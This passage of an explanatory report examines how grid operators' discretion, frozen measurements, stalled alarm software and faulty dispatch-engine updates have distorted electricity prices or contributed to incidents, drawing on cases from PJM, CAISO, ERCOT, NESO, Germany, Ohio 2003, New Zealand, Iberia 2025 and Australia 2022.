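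From January to June 2026, PJM's engine recorded 22,551 violations, counting each constraint in each interval separately, up from 11,972 a year earlier. Violations on 500-kilovolt lines rose from 1,865 to 8,920, mainly during Winter Storm Fern in January, and PJM had lowered the limit in 95 percent of those cases. On 230-kilovolt lines, PJM had lowered the limit in 74 percent of cases, and the violations included several hours in Data Center Alley on 26 May. Violations of lowered limits on these two types of line made up at least 59 percent of all violations.

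Penalties for network limits added $14.75 per MWh to the average real-time price of $72.54 in those six months. They had added $5.32 a year earlier. This increase accounts for 45 percent of the rise in the average price, more than fuel does. The penalties' contribution multiplied by all real-time demand is $5.97 billion, up $3.87 billion from a year earlier.

That sum includes some penalties that would have applied even at the full limits, so not all of it resulted from the operators' decisions. No one was billed that amount, either. In the first seven months of 2026, buyers purchased the equivalent of 98 percent of their electricity in the day-ahead market, so what they paid depends on how far day-ahead prices anticipated the penalties. The figures still show that a setting worth five percent of a line's capacity can affect the real-time price as much as a large change in fuel costs.

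### Ordering plants on outside the market

When the market result leaves out something the grid needs, an operator can order a plant to start or change its output. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) calls this exceptional dispatch. It supplied 0.41 percent of the energy used in CAISO's area in 2025, up from 0.34 percent in 2024. Plants that operators had told to run at their minimum output produced 59 percent of that energy. A common reason for these orders was to support local voltage. The day-ahead market model doesn't directly include every reliability requirement, so it may leave off a plant that is in the right place to provide that support.

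The extra cost was about $8.4 million in 2025, slightly less than the year before and about 0.1 percent of the area's wholesale costs. It arises because some plants can't cover their costs at the market price. Operators' orders can also give a seller unusual power. If only one plant can support the voltage in a town, its owner knows the operator has to call on it. CAISO therefore limits what it pays for some of these orders. Other western grid operators that use CAISO's real-time market pay only the market price for energy they order by hand, which stops a seller from profiting in this way.

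From January to July 2026, PJM paid $1,277 million in uplift, which goes to plants whose market revenue doesn't cover their costs. That was about twice as much as a year earlier, and roughly two-thirds of it was for January, the month of Winter Storm Fern. Uplift has many causes, so the total doesn't measure the cost of human intervention. In CAISO's area in California, operators' manual orders accounted for less than five percent of comparable payments in 2025.

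An order outside the market can also expose faults in the software that records it. In Texas's reliability unit commitment process, software recommends which plants to start, and operators can change the hours. An owner can opt out of the special payment rules for such an order and have ERCOT treat the plant as if the owner had chosen to run it. The software takes a snapshot to record this choice and sets a "buyback" flag for each plant.

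On 23 March 2026, the software wrongly set that flag to "N" for some plants. ERCOT's *Incorrect Reliability Unit Commitment (RUC) Opt-Out Snapshot Logic Issue Identified* (2026) attributes the error to the program skipping the snapshot check when operators extended a commitment to start earlier than the software had recommended. ERCOT announced the error on 1 April and planned to install a fix the next day. It could not correct the prices for 23 March because it had no way to determine the accurate ones.

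The system allowed what the operators did, and they had no obvious way to see that it would affect a payment record. Overrides use code that runs less often than the standard path, so testers need to try them deliberately. Testers who only accepted the software's recommendations would have missed this fault.

### When the engine doesn't deliver

The dispatch engine can also finish late or not at all, which leaves operators waiting for results even if the optimisation itself is sound. From 6 July 2026, California's 15-minute market could not consistently complete its runs and publish the results on time. CAISO's *Market Update Meeting Minutes* (2026) attributes the problem to excessive processing in the database. CAISO brought in its software vendor and the database supplier, Oracle, and staff used AI tools to search the system logs for the cause.

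Operators can do some of the engine's work by hand, but only for a limited number of plants. In a sudden shortage, PJM sends an electronic signal and an "all-call" message, and plants then load their reserves manually until the event ends. This works because every plant receives the same simple instruction. A full dispatch gives each plant a different target and keeps every line within its limit. A few people on the phone can't recalculate those targets every five minutes, so they have to accept a more expensive or more cautious result. AGC can cover small imbalances in the meantime, as long as the plants under its control can still adjust their output as needed.

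### Britain's skip rates

The most direct measure of how often a control room departs from the cheapest choice is Britain's skip rate. The National Energy System Operator (NESO) adjusts the grid through the Balancing Mechanism, a market in which owners offer to raise or lower the output of individual units. Control room engineers skip a unit when they pass it over for a more expensive one. As a simplified example, suppose they need 100 MW, and the two cheapest offers are 50 MW at £80 per MWh and 50 MW at £90. If they take the first but use a gas plant at £110 instead of the second, the skip rate is 50 percent and the extra cost is £1,000 an hour.

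NESO publishes two versions of the skip rate, both meant to count only avoidable skips. One covers every action engineers could have taken in the Balancing Mechanism, while the other, "Post System Action", is narrower. The rate fell from 43 percent in January 2025 to 32 percent in December and averaged 39 percent over the year, according to *NESO Dispatch Transparency Event* (2026) by the analysis firm Modo Energy. The firm credits better control room processes and improvements to the Open Balancing Platform, NESO's newer dispatch software. NESO set a target of 30 percent on the narrower measure for January to June 2026.

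Reports from 2026 differ on battery skip rates. In July, *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* (Lynas, 2026) reported an improvement for batteries but high skip rates for households and other customers who offer flexibility in congested parts of the network. By September, *Battery skip rates in the Balancing Mechanism are worsening in 2026* (Modo Energy, 2026) reported that skip rates for batteries were getting worse. Batteries had turned to the Balancing Mechanism that summer for their cheapest energy, so each skip may also have cost them more than before.

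NESO expects slower progress. In NESO's *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps*, an engineer writes that the easy gains are largely over and that further gains depend on changes to systems and data. A change to Britain's grid rules, known as GC0166, will supply new data, and NESO plans to revise its method when the data becomes available.

A skip rate counts passing over a unit that is £1 cheaper the same as passing over one that is £50 cheaper, so it doesn't measure cost. Whether a skip counts as avoidable also depends on the data. A battery may look cheap and available but hold too little energy to last as long as the engineer needs. NESO reissued all its skip-rate data twice in 2025, first because of how it had treated certain units and volumes and later because of a software bug (NESO, 2026). Even so, a rate near a third is too high to be explained by rare emergencies. It suggests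 that the software still doesn't give engineers an easy way to use many small units at once, which is also where NESO is looking for improvement.

### How much discretion operators should have

The best argument for discretion is that operators know about things the model omits, such as a failed meter, a bank of cloud or the quirks of a pumped storage plant. PJM (2025) also says that market prices may not fully pay for actions that are essential to reliability, even in routine conditions such as the morning rise in solar output. PJM beat its 99 percent goal on a monthly measure of balancing performance every month from January 2025 through June 2026. We can't tell from this record how many of the interventions were necessary, because nobody knows how the grid would have performed without them.

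Critics object mainly to the effect on prices. Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) lists penalties for network limits among PJM's "arbitrary mechanisms for raising prices". When a PJM operator lowers a line limit, the price responds and may indicate a shortage that doesn't exist. Keeping an intervention out of the price also has a drawback. When a California operator orders a plant to run, the plant is compensated through a side payment and the order doesn't set the price, so investors get no signal that the area needs another plant.

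Discretion is easiest to justify when operators use it rarely and record their reasons. A change they make day after day is in effect a market rule that nobody approved, and it is better to write it down, price it and let others challenge it.

After California's day-ahead market, a further run commits extra plants, and operators can raise the demand forecast in that run to guard against errors. In May 2026, the California Independent System Operator (CAISO) introduced a reserve product that buys capacity for the same purpose. Hildebrandt (2026), of CAISO's monitoring department, reports that operators made far fewer adjustments to the forecast from May to July than a year earlier. The timing is consistent with the new product reducing the adjustments, but three months of data can't rule out other causes, such as milder conditions.

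A written rule can also be worse than the judgement it replaces. In 2025, CAISO made no such adjustment on 52 percent of days and used its most cautious setting on only 4 percent. The new product was initially meant to cover 90 percent of possible forecast errors. CAISO will consider raising that to 97.5 percent for every hour of every day, although operators bought that much protection only on days when they thought it was needed. The monitor warns that the product's demand curve may be much too high in most hours.

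## When measurements freeze or monitoring tools stop

Operators can use their discretion only if they know something is wrong. A frozen reading or a stalled alarm program hides the problem because the screens still look normal. A wrong reading can distort a price, as the two-plant example showed, and if it goes into automatic generation control (AGC), it can also push the grid out of balance.

### The area control error

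AGC works to bring one figure to zero. This is the area control error, which measures how far an area's production is above or below what it should be. ENTSO-E's *Long Lasting Frequency Deviations* (2021) gives the European form:

area control error = (actual export − scheduled export) + K × (actual frequency − target frequency)

K is how many megawatts an area responds by, mainly through its governors, for each hertz the frequency is off. For continental Europe as a whole, K is about 30,000 MW per hertz, so a shortage of 600 MW lowers the frequency by about 0.02 Hz, or 20 millihertz (mHz).

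Suppose one area has a K of 6,000 MW per hertz and a scheduled export of 1,000 MW, and it loses a 600 MW plant. The frequency falls by 20 mHz. Governors inside the area add 120 MW and governors elsewhere add 480 MW, so the area's export drops to 520 MW. Its area control error is −480 − 120 = −600 MW, which equals the output it lost, and AGC raises the output of its other plants by that amount. The other areas together export 480 MW more than scheduled, but their frequency terms add up to −480 MW. Their errors are therefore zero, and only AGC in the area that lost the plant makes a correction.

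Now suppose that no plant fails, but the reading on one of the area's lines freezes at 700 MW. The real flow on that line later drops to 100 MW while the other lines carry 600 MW more. The area still exports 1,000 MW, but the controller adds up 1,600 MW and calculates a surplus of 600 MW. It lowers the plants until its error reaches zero, and by then the area is 600 MW short:

| | Actual | In the controller |
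|---|---|---|
| Export compared with schedule | −480 MW | +120 MW |
| K × frequency deviation | −120 MW | −120 MW |
| Area control error | −600 MW | 0 MW |

According to the controller's figures, the area is exporting an extra 120 MW to help with another area's shortage. Governors across the grid make up the missing power, and the frequency stays 20 mHz low while the reading is frozen.

### Germany and Austria, January 2019

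At 13:25 on 9 January 2019, a telecommunication line failed between the substations of St. Peter in Austria and Simbach in Germany, and the German operator TenneT stopped receiving new readings for four lines to Austria. ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Significant Frequency Deviations* reconstructs what followed.

German wind farms were producing 34 GW at that moment, and the four lines carried 723 MW to Austria. Wind output then fell to as little as 4 GW, and the flow reversed, with up to 330 MW coming from Austria. TenneT's controller was still using the 723 MW reading, so the error grew to about 1,000 MW. The controller lowered production to remove a surplus that didn't exist. TenneT also passed the frozen readings to Amprion, another German operator, which used them to calculate the balance for Germany as a whole, so the national figure looked normal too.

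According to ENTSO-E, the frequency averaged about 30 mHz too low over the next 44 hours. Clocks that count the grid's cycles lost 70 seconds in that time, which implies an average closer to 22 mHz. Either way the deviation was small, but it used up part of the reserve that governors hold for sudden losses.

The larger drop came on the evening of 10 January. Electricity contracts run in fixed blocks of time, so many plants change their output abruptly on the hour, while demand changes smoothly. The mismatch disturbs the frequency every day, mostly in the morning and evening. At 21:00, the scheduled exchanges of France, Spain, Portugal and Switzerland each changed by more than 2 GW. The frequency was already about 60 mHz low, and at 21:02 it fell to 49.808 Hz, the largest deviation since 2006.

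The frozen readings account for only part of those 60 mHz. Using the 2019 investigation's conversion factor of 27,000 MW per hertz, an error of 1,000 MW lowers the frequency by about 37 mHz. A standing shortfall averaging 83 MW in the block made up of Serbia, North Macedonia and Montenegro adds another 3 mHz. That leaves about 20 mHz unexplained, although the conversion factor varies with the plants that are running.

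According to ENTSO-E's public summary, the frequency was at 49.8 Hz for nine seconds. In the investigation, nine seconds is instead the length of the alert. The frequency was more than 100 mHz too low for five minutes and nine seconds, and under European rules an alert begins once such a deviation has lasted five minutes.

Automatic equipment stopped the fall in frequency. In France, it cut 1,250 MW of industrial demand within five seconds and up to 1,700 MW within 30, under contracts that allow this. Operators in the Serbian control room also helped when they noticed the low frequency and kept a 300 MW pumped storage unit generating, which they had planned to disconnect at that time. Four minutes after frequency reached its lowest point, Amprion manually disconnected a further 124 MW of contracted demand.

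The same public summary says that the security of supply "was never endangered", but the investigation found that almost all the first reserve was in use. The grid could not have withstood another large disturbance without further measures, such as cutting off more industrial customers or shedding load.

### Why the fault lasted 44 hours

The equipment at St. Peter sent a reading only when the value changed, so a failed communication link looked the same as a steady flow. TenneT's controller should have had two independent values for each line, but for these four lines the system duplicated a single reading and treated the copies as the first and second values. Staff checked the controller's inputs at 17:00 on 10 January. The two values agreed and the area control error looked normal, so they did not investigate further.

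Amprion's staff had noticed the low frequency at 10:00 that morning. Amprion and the Swiss operator Swissgrid, which jointly coordinate the continental grid, added up the area control errors of all the operators. The total was positive, which would mean a surplus, yet the frequency was low. They correctly concluded that at least one operator was using wrong data, but they couldn't tell from the figures which one.

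TenneT tried again at 23:00. Staff phoned every neighbour and compared the flows on each border line, and all of them matched. But the values they read out came from different measuring points than the controller's inputs. Those values were correct, and TenneT's state estimator had been using them all along. On the morning of 11 January, staff compared the controller's inputs with the measured line flows, found the difference and corrected it at 09:37.

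The formal procedures did not help much either. They set off an investigation when the frequency was more than 50 mHz off for 15 minutes, and the average deviation was well below that. European operators have since agreed on additional checks, which ENTSO-E describes in its 2021 report:

| Check | What it would have done in January 2019 |
|---|---|
| Alarm if a reading doesn't change for, say, one minute | Pointed to the four lines soon after 13:25 on 9 January |
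| Separate sources and communication paths for the first and second values | Made the two values differ as soon as the flow changed |
| Continuous comparison of readings with the state estimator's results | Exposed the difference that staff found on 11 January |
| Test that the flows into and out of a substation add up to zero | Shown a mismatch at the substation once the flow changed |
| Alarm if grid-driven clocks drift by more than six seconds in four hours | Shown that something was wrong, but not where |

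The clock alarm is the least convincing of these. Between 13:25 on 9 January and 10:00 the next morning, the clocks lost 29 seconds, or about 5.6 seconds every four hours. That is just under the threshold, so the alarm might not have sounded much before Amprion's staff noticed the problem. It also wouldn't have helped them find the bad readings, which took the longest. The alarm for unchanged readings addresses that directly, but engineers have to set it loosely enough that a line with a steady flow doesn't keep triggering it.

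### Ohio, August 2003

Unlike Amprion's staff, who knew from the morning of 10 January that something was wrong somewhere, control room staff at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy didn't know on 14 August 2003 that there was a problem. The blackout that followed left 50 million people without power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*.

A control room has far too many readings for people to watch them all, so operators rely on alarms to direct their attention. FirstEnergy's alarm program stalled shortly after 14:14 while it was processing an event. New data piled up behind the event until it overflowed the program's memory buffers. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* gives the sequence:

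| Time | What happened | What the control room knew |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrived | Nothing of the failure |
| 14:20 to 14:25 | Terminals at some substations stopped working | A technician reported one of them at 14:36 |
| 14:27 | A 345-kilovolt line disconnected and reconnected | The neighbouring utility AEP phoned at 14:32, but FirstEnergy had no alarm or log entry |
| 14:41 | The main server failed and a backup took over | Nothing, although the computer support staff got an automatic page |
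| 14:54 | The backup failed too | Nothing, although support staff got another page |
| 15:05 | The Harding-Chamberlin line, also 345 kilovolts, went out of service | Nothing |
| 15:08 | Support staff restarted the main server | Nothing, and the alarm program was still frozen |

The backup server failed because the alarm program was still stalled when it moved there. With both servers down, the operators' screens took up to 59 seconds to refresh instead of the usual one to three. AGC also stopped, though this doesn't seem to have contributed to the blackout. Paper charts on the wall kept scrolling while their pens drew a flat line at the last valid measurement, much like the frozen readings in Germany. There is no sign that any operator noticed the flat lines.

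The support staff knew about the server failures and were working on them, but they didn't tell the operators. After the restart, the diagnostics showed every program running, so the staff believed they had solved the problem. They didn't ask the control room whether alarms were coming in again.

FirstEnergy's other software was still collecting correct measurements for most of this time. If the operators had known that the alarms had failed, they could have checked the screens one by one, though this would have been slow and they might have missed things. Instead, they took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing had changed. When neighbours and field staff phoned to report trouble, the operators discounted the reports because they were relying on outdated information.

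MISO, the reliability coordinator for FirstEnergy's area, should have caught the problem. It was still receiving correct data from the utility, but its state estimator was not working properly. A state estimator needs an accurate model of which lines are in service. If the model includes a line that has disconnected, the measured flows don't fit any solution, and the program may fail to produce one. The loss of a line in western Ohio at 14:02 contributed to such a failure. That loss did not affect flows in FirstEnergy's area, but without a working estimator MISO couldn't fully identify FirstEnergy's condition until 16:04.

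By then the grid had been in danger for an hour. Simulations by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force show that from 15:05 on, losing certain additional lines or plants would have overloaded others beyond their emergency limits. FirstEnergy did not check for this then, or after it lost a large generating unit at 13:31, when its alarms were still working. It did not do such studies routinely.

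NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) does not count "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and attributes the blackout to people's decisions and failures to act. The test that FirstEnergy skipped at 13:31 and the silence of its support staff are evidence for this view. Still, the operators could hardly respond to line outages that nothing had shown them. A utility that expects its operators to act on alarms needs some way to tell them when the alarms stop working.

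### Rules for monitoring the alarms

FirstEnergy's system had no such warning. The fourth requirement of NERC's *TOP-010-1* now obliges transmission operators and balancing authorities to have an "alarm process monitor" that notifies system operators when the alarm program fails. A page to the computer support staff, like the ones in 2003, would therefore not be enough. NERC's *Proposed Reliability Standards IRO-018-1 and TOP-010-1* also includes a related standard for reliability coordinators, which requires a procedure for dealing with the quality of real-time data. According to a NERC filing from November 2016, FERC issued its order on the two standards on 22 September that year, 13 years after the blackout.

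The requirement does not specify a method. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) mentions "heartbeat" and "watchdog" monitors, which typically expect a regular signal from the alarm program and raise a warning if it stops. After the restart in Ohio, the diagnostics showed that the alarm program was running, although it was producing nothing. A monitor that checks only whether the program is running would also have missed the failure. It would be safer to periodically send a test alarm through the whole system and confirm that it reaches an operator's screen.

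### New Zealand's load-shedding tool, August 2021

Errors in software that staff almost never use can go unnoticed for years. On 9 August 2021, one of the coldest nights of the year, New Zealand's electricity demand reached a record. The system operator, Transpower, had no more generation to call on and too little reserve to cover the loss of the largest generator. At 18:47 it told all distributors, the companies that run the local networks, to reduce their demand by 1 percent. Total demand fell by that much within about six minutes and then kept falling.

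At 19:09 Transpower followed up with an individual limit in megawatts for each distributor and for large customers connected directly to the grid. A program called the load shed and restore tool had calculated these limits. It was meant to divide the cut fairly but did not. According to the *Immediate assurance review of the 9 August 2021 demand management event* (2021) by the Electricity Authority, the country's regulator, some distributors were told to disconnect large numbers of customers, while others received limits above the demand they had started with.

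The distributors caught the error because the numbers made no sense for their own networks. They called Transpower, which stopped using the tool. At 20:20, Transpower told every distributor to increase demand by 5 percent. It would otherwise have used the tool again to work out how much demand each distributor could restore, repeating the same mistakes.

The tool was 14 years old. Transpower had used it in local emergencies with a few companies and in annual staff training, but never in a real national emergency. Staff had to set it up by hand each time, entering the size of the cut and the regions and companies involved. Comparing each limit with the company's current demand before the notice went out would have shown that some limits required no cut.

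The Electricity Authority's *9 August 2021 demand management event* (2022) reports that about 34,000 customers lost power without warning, more than 17,000 of them in the Waikato region. The tool can't account for all of these outages, because some distributors had already begun to disconnect customers after the 18:47 notice, when they had no water heaters or other flexible demand left to switch off. Transpower accepts that its procedures, communication and allocation error led to "some additional households" losing power, and adds that it couldn't see how much flexible demand the distributors were using. The Electricity Authority's *Authority's final review maintains Transpower's errors led to 9 August power cuts* is more critical, concluding that Transpower's coordination and communication failures led to unnecessary disconnections.

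A separate investigation for the government called the notice "remarkably faulty" but praised the staff. Its findings, published by interest.co.nz, credit them with avoiding the next line of defence, which would have automatically disconnected 16 percent of the country's demand. The regulator recommended that Transpower review the tool and its data before using it again. It also wanted regular maintenance of all such emergency tools and an annual exercise for the whole industry. Such an exercise lets distributors see their limits and object to them outside an emergency.

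### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

In Germany, Ohio and New Zealand, people had time to act but lacked the right information. In Spain on 28 April 2025, the main difficulty was a lack of time. People had to switch on some of the equipment that could have lowered the voltage, and the voltage rose faster than they could do so.

Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid in every cycle without doing lasting work. Equipment that supplies reactive power, such as a lightly loaded transmission line, raises the voltage. Equipment that absorbs it, such as a shunt reactor (a large coil at a substation), lowers the voltage.

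In the half hour before the blackout, power and voltage on the grid twice began to swing. Operators in Spain and France stopped the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, as their common protocol prescribed. Both measures reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage. The voltage had also been low at times during the swings, and operators had disconnected some reactors to support it. At 12:32, about 58 percent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, according to ENTSO-E's media briefing *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026).

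The voltage started to climb at 12:32:00. At 12:32:57 the high voltage disconnected a transformer near Granada, and 355 MW of generation was lost. Another 727 MW was lost near Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW across several provinces over the next two seconds. Each loss removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and disconnected more plants. By 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. Operators had 57 seconds from the start of the rise to the first loss, and 24 more before the peninsula was separated from its neighbours, which was not enough time to connect the remaining reactors by hand.

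The manual reactors were one cause among several, and probably not the most important. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the panel's report, describes voltage control as the central problem. Under the Spanish rules of the time, wind and solar plants kept their reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output. When about 500 MW of large renewable plants reduced their output after 12:32, they also absorbed less reactive power as the voltage was rising, whereas plants that responded to voltage would have absorbed more.

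Conventional plants were required to help control voltage, but several large ones reached the required reactive output less than 75 percent of the time. The rules did not specify how quickly they had to respond, and they faced no penalty for missing the target. Spain also let its 400-kilovolt grid run at up to 435 kilovolts on occasion, compared with 420 elsewhere in Europe. Some plants only had to stay connected up to 435 kilovolts, so they could disconnect while the grid was still within its limit. Small rooftop solar systems, which the operators could neither monitor nor control, also switched off.

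The panel and the Spanish operator emphasise different items on this list. Red Eléctrica (2025) argues that its reactors worked correctly and that static equipment can't replace the continuous response that certain power plants were required to provide. The operator is right that a reactor is either on or off, whereas a well-controlled generator can follow the voltage continuously. But the panel's simulations show that a larger margin of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, and more than 40 percent of the reactor capacity was idle. Damian Cortinas, ENTSO-E's president, told reporters that there was "no single cause" (Euronews, 2026).

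Not all of the automation helped the grid that day. Load shedding operated as designed in both countries, but it responds to low frequency and could not stop a cascade caused by high voltage. In the simulations, more spinning mass would not have kept the peninsula connected to the rest of Europe either. Many plants also had protection settings that differed from the requirements. Some disconnected at too low a voltage, and some did so without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass.

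The panel recommends that operators put shunt reactors under automatic control. It also asks that plants respond to voltage where possible, that Spain keep to the common European voltage range, and that grid operators verify the protection settings of power plants. The recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no mandate to follow them up. With automatic reactors, the control room would no longer have to act within a minute, but engineers would have to choose the voltages at which each reactor switches on and off. If they chose badly, reactors could disconnect during a voltage dip and stay off as the voltage recovered, roughly as happened on 28 April, when the switching was done by hand.

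## False shortages from wrong inputs and faulty updates

In the two-plant example, one wrong capacity reading raised the price from $50 to $1,050 on a grid with enough reserve. On real grids, false shortages have come from bad data, such as a wrong reading from a power plant, from bad code in the dispatch engine, and from the default values the engine uses when data is missing. These faults need different remedies, such as better telemetry for wrong readings and better software testing for programming mistakes.

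### Australia, 10 August 2022

The Australian operator AEMO caused an hour of false scarcity while trying to prevent a different problem. In early 2022, its dispatch engine failed to reach a solution in one offline run for a study of congestion costs, and AEMO concluded that the same could happen in live dispatch. According to AEMO's *Scheduling Error Report* (2022), the operator developed an update to keep the engine from taking unacceptably long to solve. AEMO classed the update as "non-functional", meaning that it would not change the engine's inputs, calculations or results.

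The results were wrong from the first run:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:30 | The new version went live, and reserve requirements jumped |
| About 12:10 | Staff identified the software as the probable cause and began to reverse the change |
| 12:35 | The last of 13 affected dispatch intervals ended, and the old version took over |
| 13:11 | AEMO sent the market its first notice about the event |

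The fault was in how the new version calculated constraints. The left side of each constraint in the Australian engine contains quantities the engine can set, such as a plant's output. The right side contains values it cannot change, such as how much reserve the grid needs in case a large plant or customer suddenly disconnects.

Many constraints have terms in common on their right-hand sides, so engineers write each shared term once and reuse it. Every shared term has a default value in case data are missing. The new version calculated only the first shared term in each constraint and used the default for all the others, so constraints with a single shared term still worked.

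One of the constraints that failed covers the sudden loss of a potline, a row of smelting cells, at Boyne Island in Queensland. Losing such a large customer would push the frequency up, so the grid needs reserve that can bring it down within six seconds:

reserve required = largest potline load + mainland load relief + 4 × Tasmanian load relief

Load relief is the change in customers' demand when the frequency moves, for example because motors turn faster or slower. The engine calculated the mainland term correctly because it came first. The Tasmanian term is normally close to zero, but its default was 1,100. Multiplied by four, this default added 4,400 MW and raised the total requirement above 4,500 MW.

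The same fault affected four types of reserve, which raise or lower the frequency within 6 or 60 seconds. The engine ordered almost five times the normal amount of these reserves and still couldn't meet the requirements. Their prices reached the market cap of A$15,500 per MWh in every region. Tasmania's energy price was also at or near the cap, because the engine schedules energy and reserve together and was holding back energy to provide more reserve.

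Other constraints limit wind and solar farms in far north Queensland when too few synchronous generators are running. These generators turn in step with the grid and help keep its voltage steady. The constraints count them using several shared terms, which defaulted to zero, so the engine counted too few generators and cut back the wind and solar farms. Two more constraints used a zero that meant a transmission line was out of service, although the line was working.

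Because of the error, about 1,000 MW of wind and solar generation received orders to produce less. AEMO found no threat to power system security. The grid had more reserve than usual during that hour, but the price was wrong.

### Why testing and certification missed the error

An external firm certifies changes to AEMO's engine. It can check whether the mathematics follows the market rules and whether the software follows the mathematics. Because AEMO had classed the update as non-functional, the firm certified only the software.

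The firm used test cases that AEMO had developed and both had agreed were suitable. None included a constraint with more than one shared term on the right-hand side, so the tests could not have found the fault. AEMO's other tests focused on solution time. The update had entered pre-production, a copy of the live system, in March, and the trial there also focused on solution time. The update was as fast as intended, and it passed.

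A change that shouldn't affect the results is easier to test than most, because the old version's output shows what the results should be. Engineers can run both versions on the same recorded inputs and look for any difference. Comparing a few ordinary intervals would have revealed the fault here, because it distorted every interval from the first one on. AEMO made this comparison afterwards to work out the correct prices.

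The automatic price review wasn't triggered either, because it requires both a large change in a regional energy price and a change in the flow between regions. Reserve prices alone can't trigger it.

Another automatic procedure made some of the results look more reliable than they were. When penalties for broken limits would push a price past the cap, the system relaxes those limits and recalculates to find a usable price, without changing the plants' orders. On 10 August this procedure found a price for seven of the 13 intervals, and AEMO's system published those prices as "resolved", even though they still came from the faulty version of the engine. AEMO revised the prices for the other six intervals later that day and replaced these seven on 11 August.

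The non-functional label also delayed the control room's response. AEMO had not announced the update widely within the organisation, so operational staff saw constraints failing without knowing that the software had just changed. They took eight intervals to connect the failures to the update, and it was five more before the old version was running again. In Ohio in 2003, support staff likewise had information about the computers that the operators needed but did not have.

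If the staff on shift had known about the update, they could have reversed it before investigating. This carried little risk, because the old version had run the market until 11:30 that morning and the problem the update was meant to prevent had so far appeared only offline.

AEMO's remedies cover most of these gaps. It planned to add the affected constraint types to its test cases and to tell more people about changes to critical software, whatever category the change falls under. It also planned to have key business and IT staff on standby when a change goes live. AEMO called its delay in informing the market "not acceptable" and promised to send alerts about major software incidents without waiting to learn the cause.

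### How generators reacted to the false prices

During the affected intervals, solar output fell by 1,750 MW and wind output by almost 2,000 MW, and hydro and gas plants replaced most of the lost output. The combined drop was far larger than the 1,000 MW that the error held back directly, partly because the owners of several generators, mainly wind and solar farms, changed their offers so that they would produce less, citing high reserve prices.

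Their reaction made sense. Australian generators pay for part of the reserve in proportion to the energy they produce, so a solar farm could lose money by running while reserve cost A$15,500. The owners had little reason to doubt the prices. Automatic notices marked some prices as subject to review, but AEMO didn't mention a software problem until 13:11, more than half an hour after it had ended.

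AEMO estimated that the extra reserve and energy would have cost about A$200 million at the false prices. It avoided this cost by recalculating every price with the old version of the software by the end of the next day, but it could not undo what the plants had already done.

Plants that had received orders to produce too little could claim compensation. According to the Dispute Resolution Panel's *Application for compensation in relation to the scheduling error* (2023), ten claimants were entitled to a total of about A$228,000. Nearly half went to Hydro-Electric Corporation. To calculate the losses, AEMO compared the actual orders with those the old version would have issued, using the offers that owners had submitted that day. Output that an owner had withdrawn because of the false prices therefore didn't count as a loss.

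The Dispute Resolution Panel also noted that the cause was unusual. Most of the scheduling errors that had led to such rulings came from an isolated data error or a badly written constraint, which affects only one part of the calculation. This error was in the engine itself and affected constraints across the whole system.

### Texas, 30 May 2019

At 14:50 on 30 May 2019, the electricity price in Texas jumped because the power company Calpine had sent wrong telemetry to the grid operator, ERCOT. Aspire Commodities (2019), a trading firm that lost money on electricity futures that day and filed a complaint, reports that ERCOT told market participants a few days later that the upper and lower output limits of Calpine's plants had arrived as zero. ERCOT's dispatch software worked as designed, but it had no capacity to use from those plants and so produced a false shortage.

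ERCOT's software filters incoming data and would have rejected a negative number, for example. ERCOT's *May 30, 2019 Pricing Event* (2019) explains that zero passed the filter because that is the value for a plant that is switched off. The filter did not catch that the values were zero for a large company's whole fleet at once, which would be extraordinary.

Aspire puts the missing capacity at 6,000 to 7,000 MW and says the price rose from $37 to the cap of $9,000 per MWh. Griddy, an electricity retailer, mentioned about 4,000 MW in a message to its customers that day. A real loss of either size would have caused a steep drop in frequency, and Aspire points out that the frequency never fell to an alert level.

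ERCOT's operators noticed that the telemetry did not match the grid. They started a run by hand at 14:52 instead of waiting for the next automatic run at 14:55. By then the readings were correct again, and the price came down.

Texas settles real-time electricity in 15-minute blocks. Two minutes at $9,000 and 13 minutes at $37 average about $1,230, close to the $1,359 that Aspire reports for the block. If the false price had lasted three more minutes, until 14:55, the average would have been around $3,000.

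The cost is disputed. Aspire estimated it at $18.4 million by multiplying the average price by all demand in those 15 minutes, which gives $18.9 million, and subtracting the roughly $0.5 million that electricity cost in the blocks before and after. This estimate assumes that all the electricity was bought at the real-time price. Companies that had bought in advance paid less, so the real cost was probably lower. BloombergQuint's *Blunder That Sent Power Prices Surging 24,000% Ends Up on Bills* reports that ERCOT disputed the figure without offering its own, and that a Calpine spokesman called it "way off". Griddy passed wholesale prices on to households but absorbed this cost, which the Houston Chronicle (2019) puts at nearly $3 per customer.

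The false price also had effects outside ERCOT's market. According to Aspire, the contract for power during the rest of that day rose from $30 to $86, and futures for July and August rose from $93 to $99. Aspire also claims that customers who had agreed to cut their demand in an emergency reduced it by well over 1,000 MW. With no plant actually lost, a sudden drop that large would push the frequency up and leave operators with a real imbalance to correct.

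Aspire also says in its complaint that the engine had lost a similar amount of capacity at 11:42, in a run that didn't set prices, so nobody paid for the error. If that is right, ERCOT could have discovered about three hours earlier that the filter was letting impossible data through.

Aspire called for a review of the pros and cons of other US market designs, which it says use state estimator data rather than what market participants report. Using the estimator would help with some errors. If the meters on a plant's lines show 400 MW flowing out, its maximum output can't be zero, and a program could compare the two figures before every run. Rejecting all sudden zeros would be riskier, because a company can lose many plants at once, for instance when its gas supply fails, and the engine would then still include capacity that no longer exists. Validation software can also be faulty. ERCOT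 (2026) found that validation software in Texas had wrongly set some customers' reserve readings to zero from 29 April to 19 May 2026.

### Who made the mistake

ERCOT did not correct the price of 30 May 2019. Its rules require a correction when a market result is invalid, and missing, stale or incorrect data "may" make it invalid. ERCOT interprets this as covering its own data errors but not those of market participants. It adds in its *Reply to Aspire's Exceptions to Proposal for Decision* (2020) that it had long followed this practice and that fewer corrections after the fact make the market more certain.

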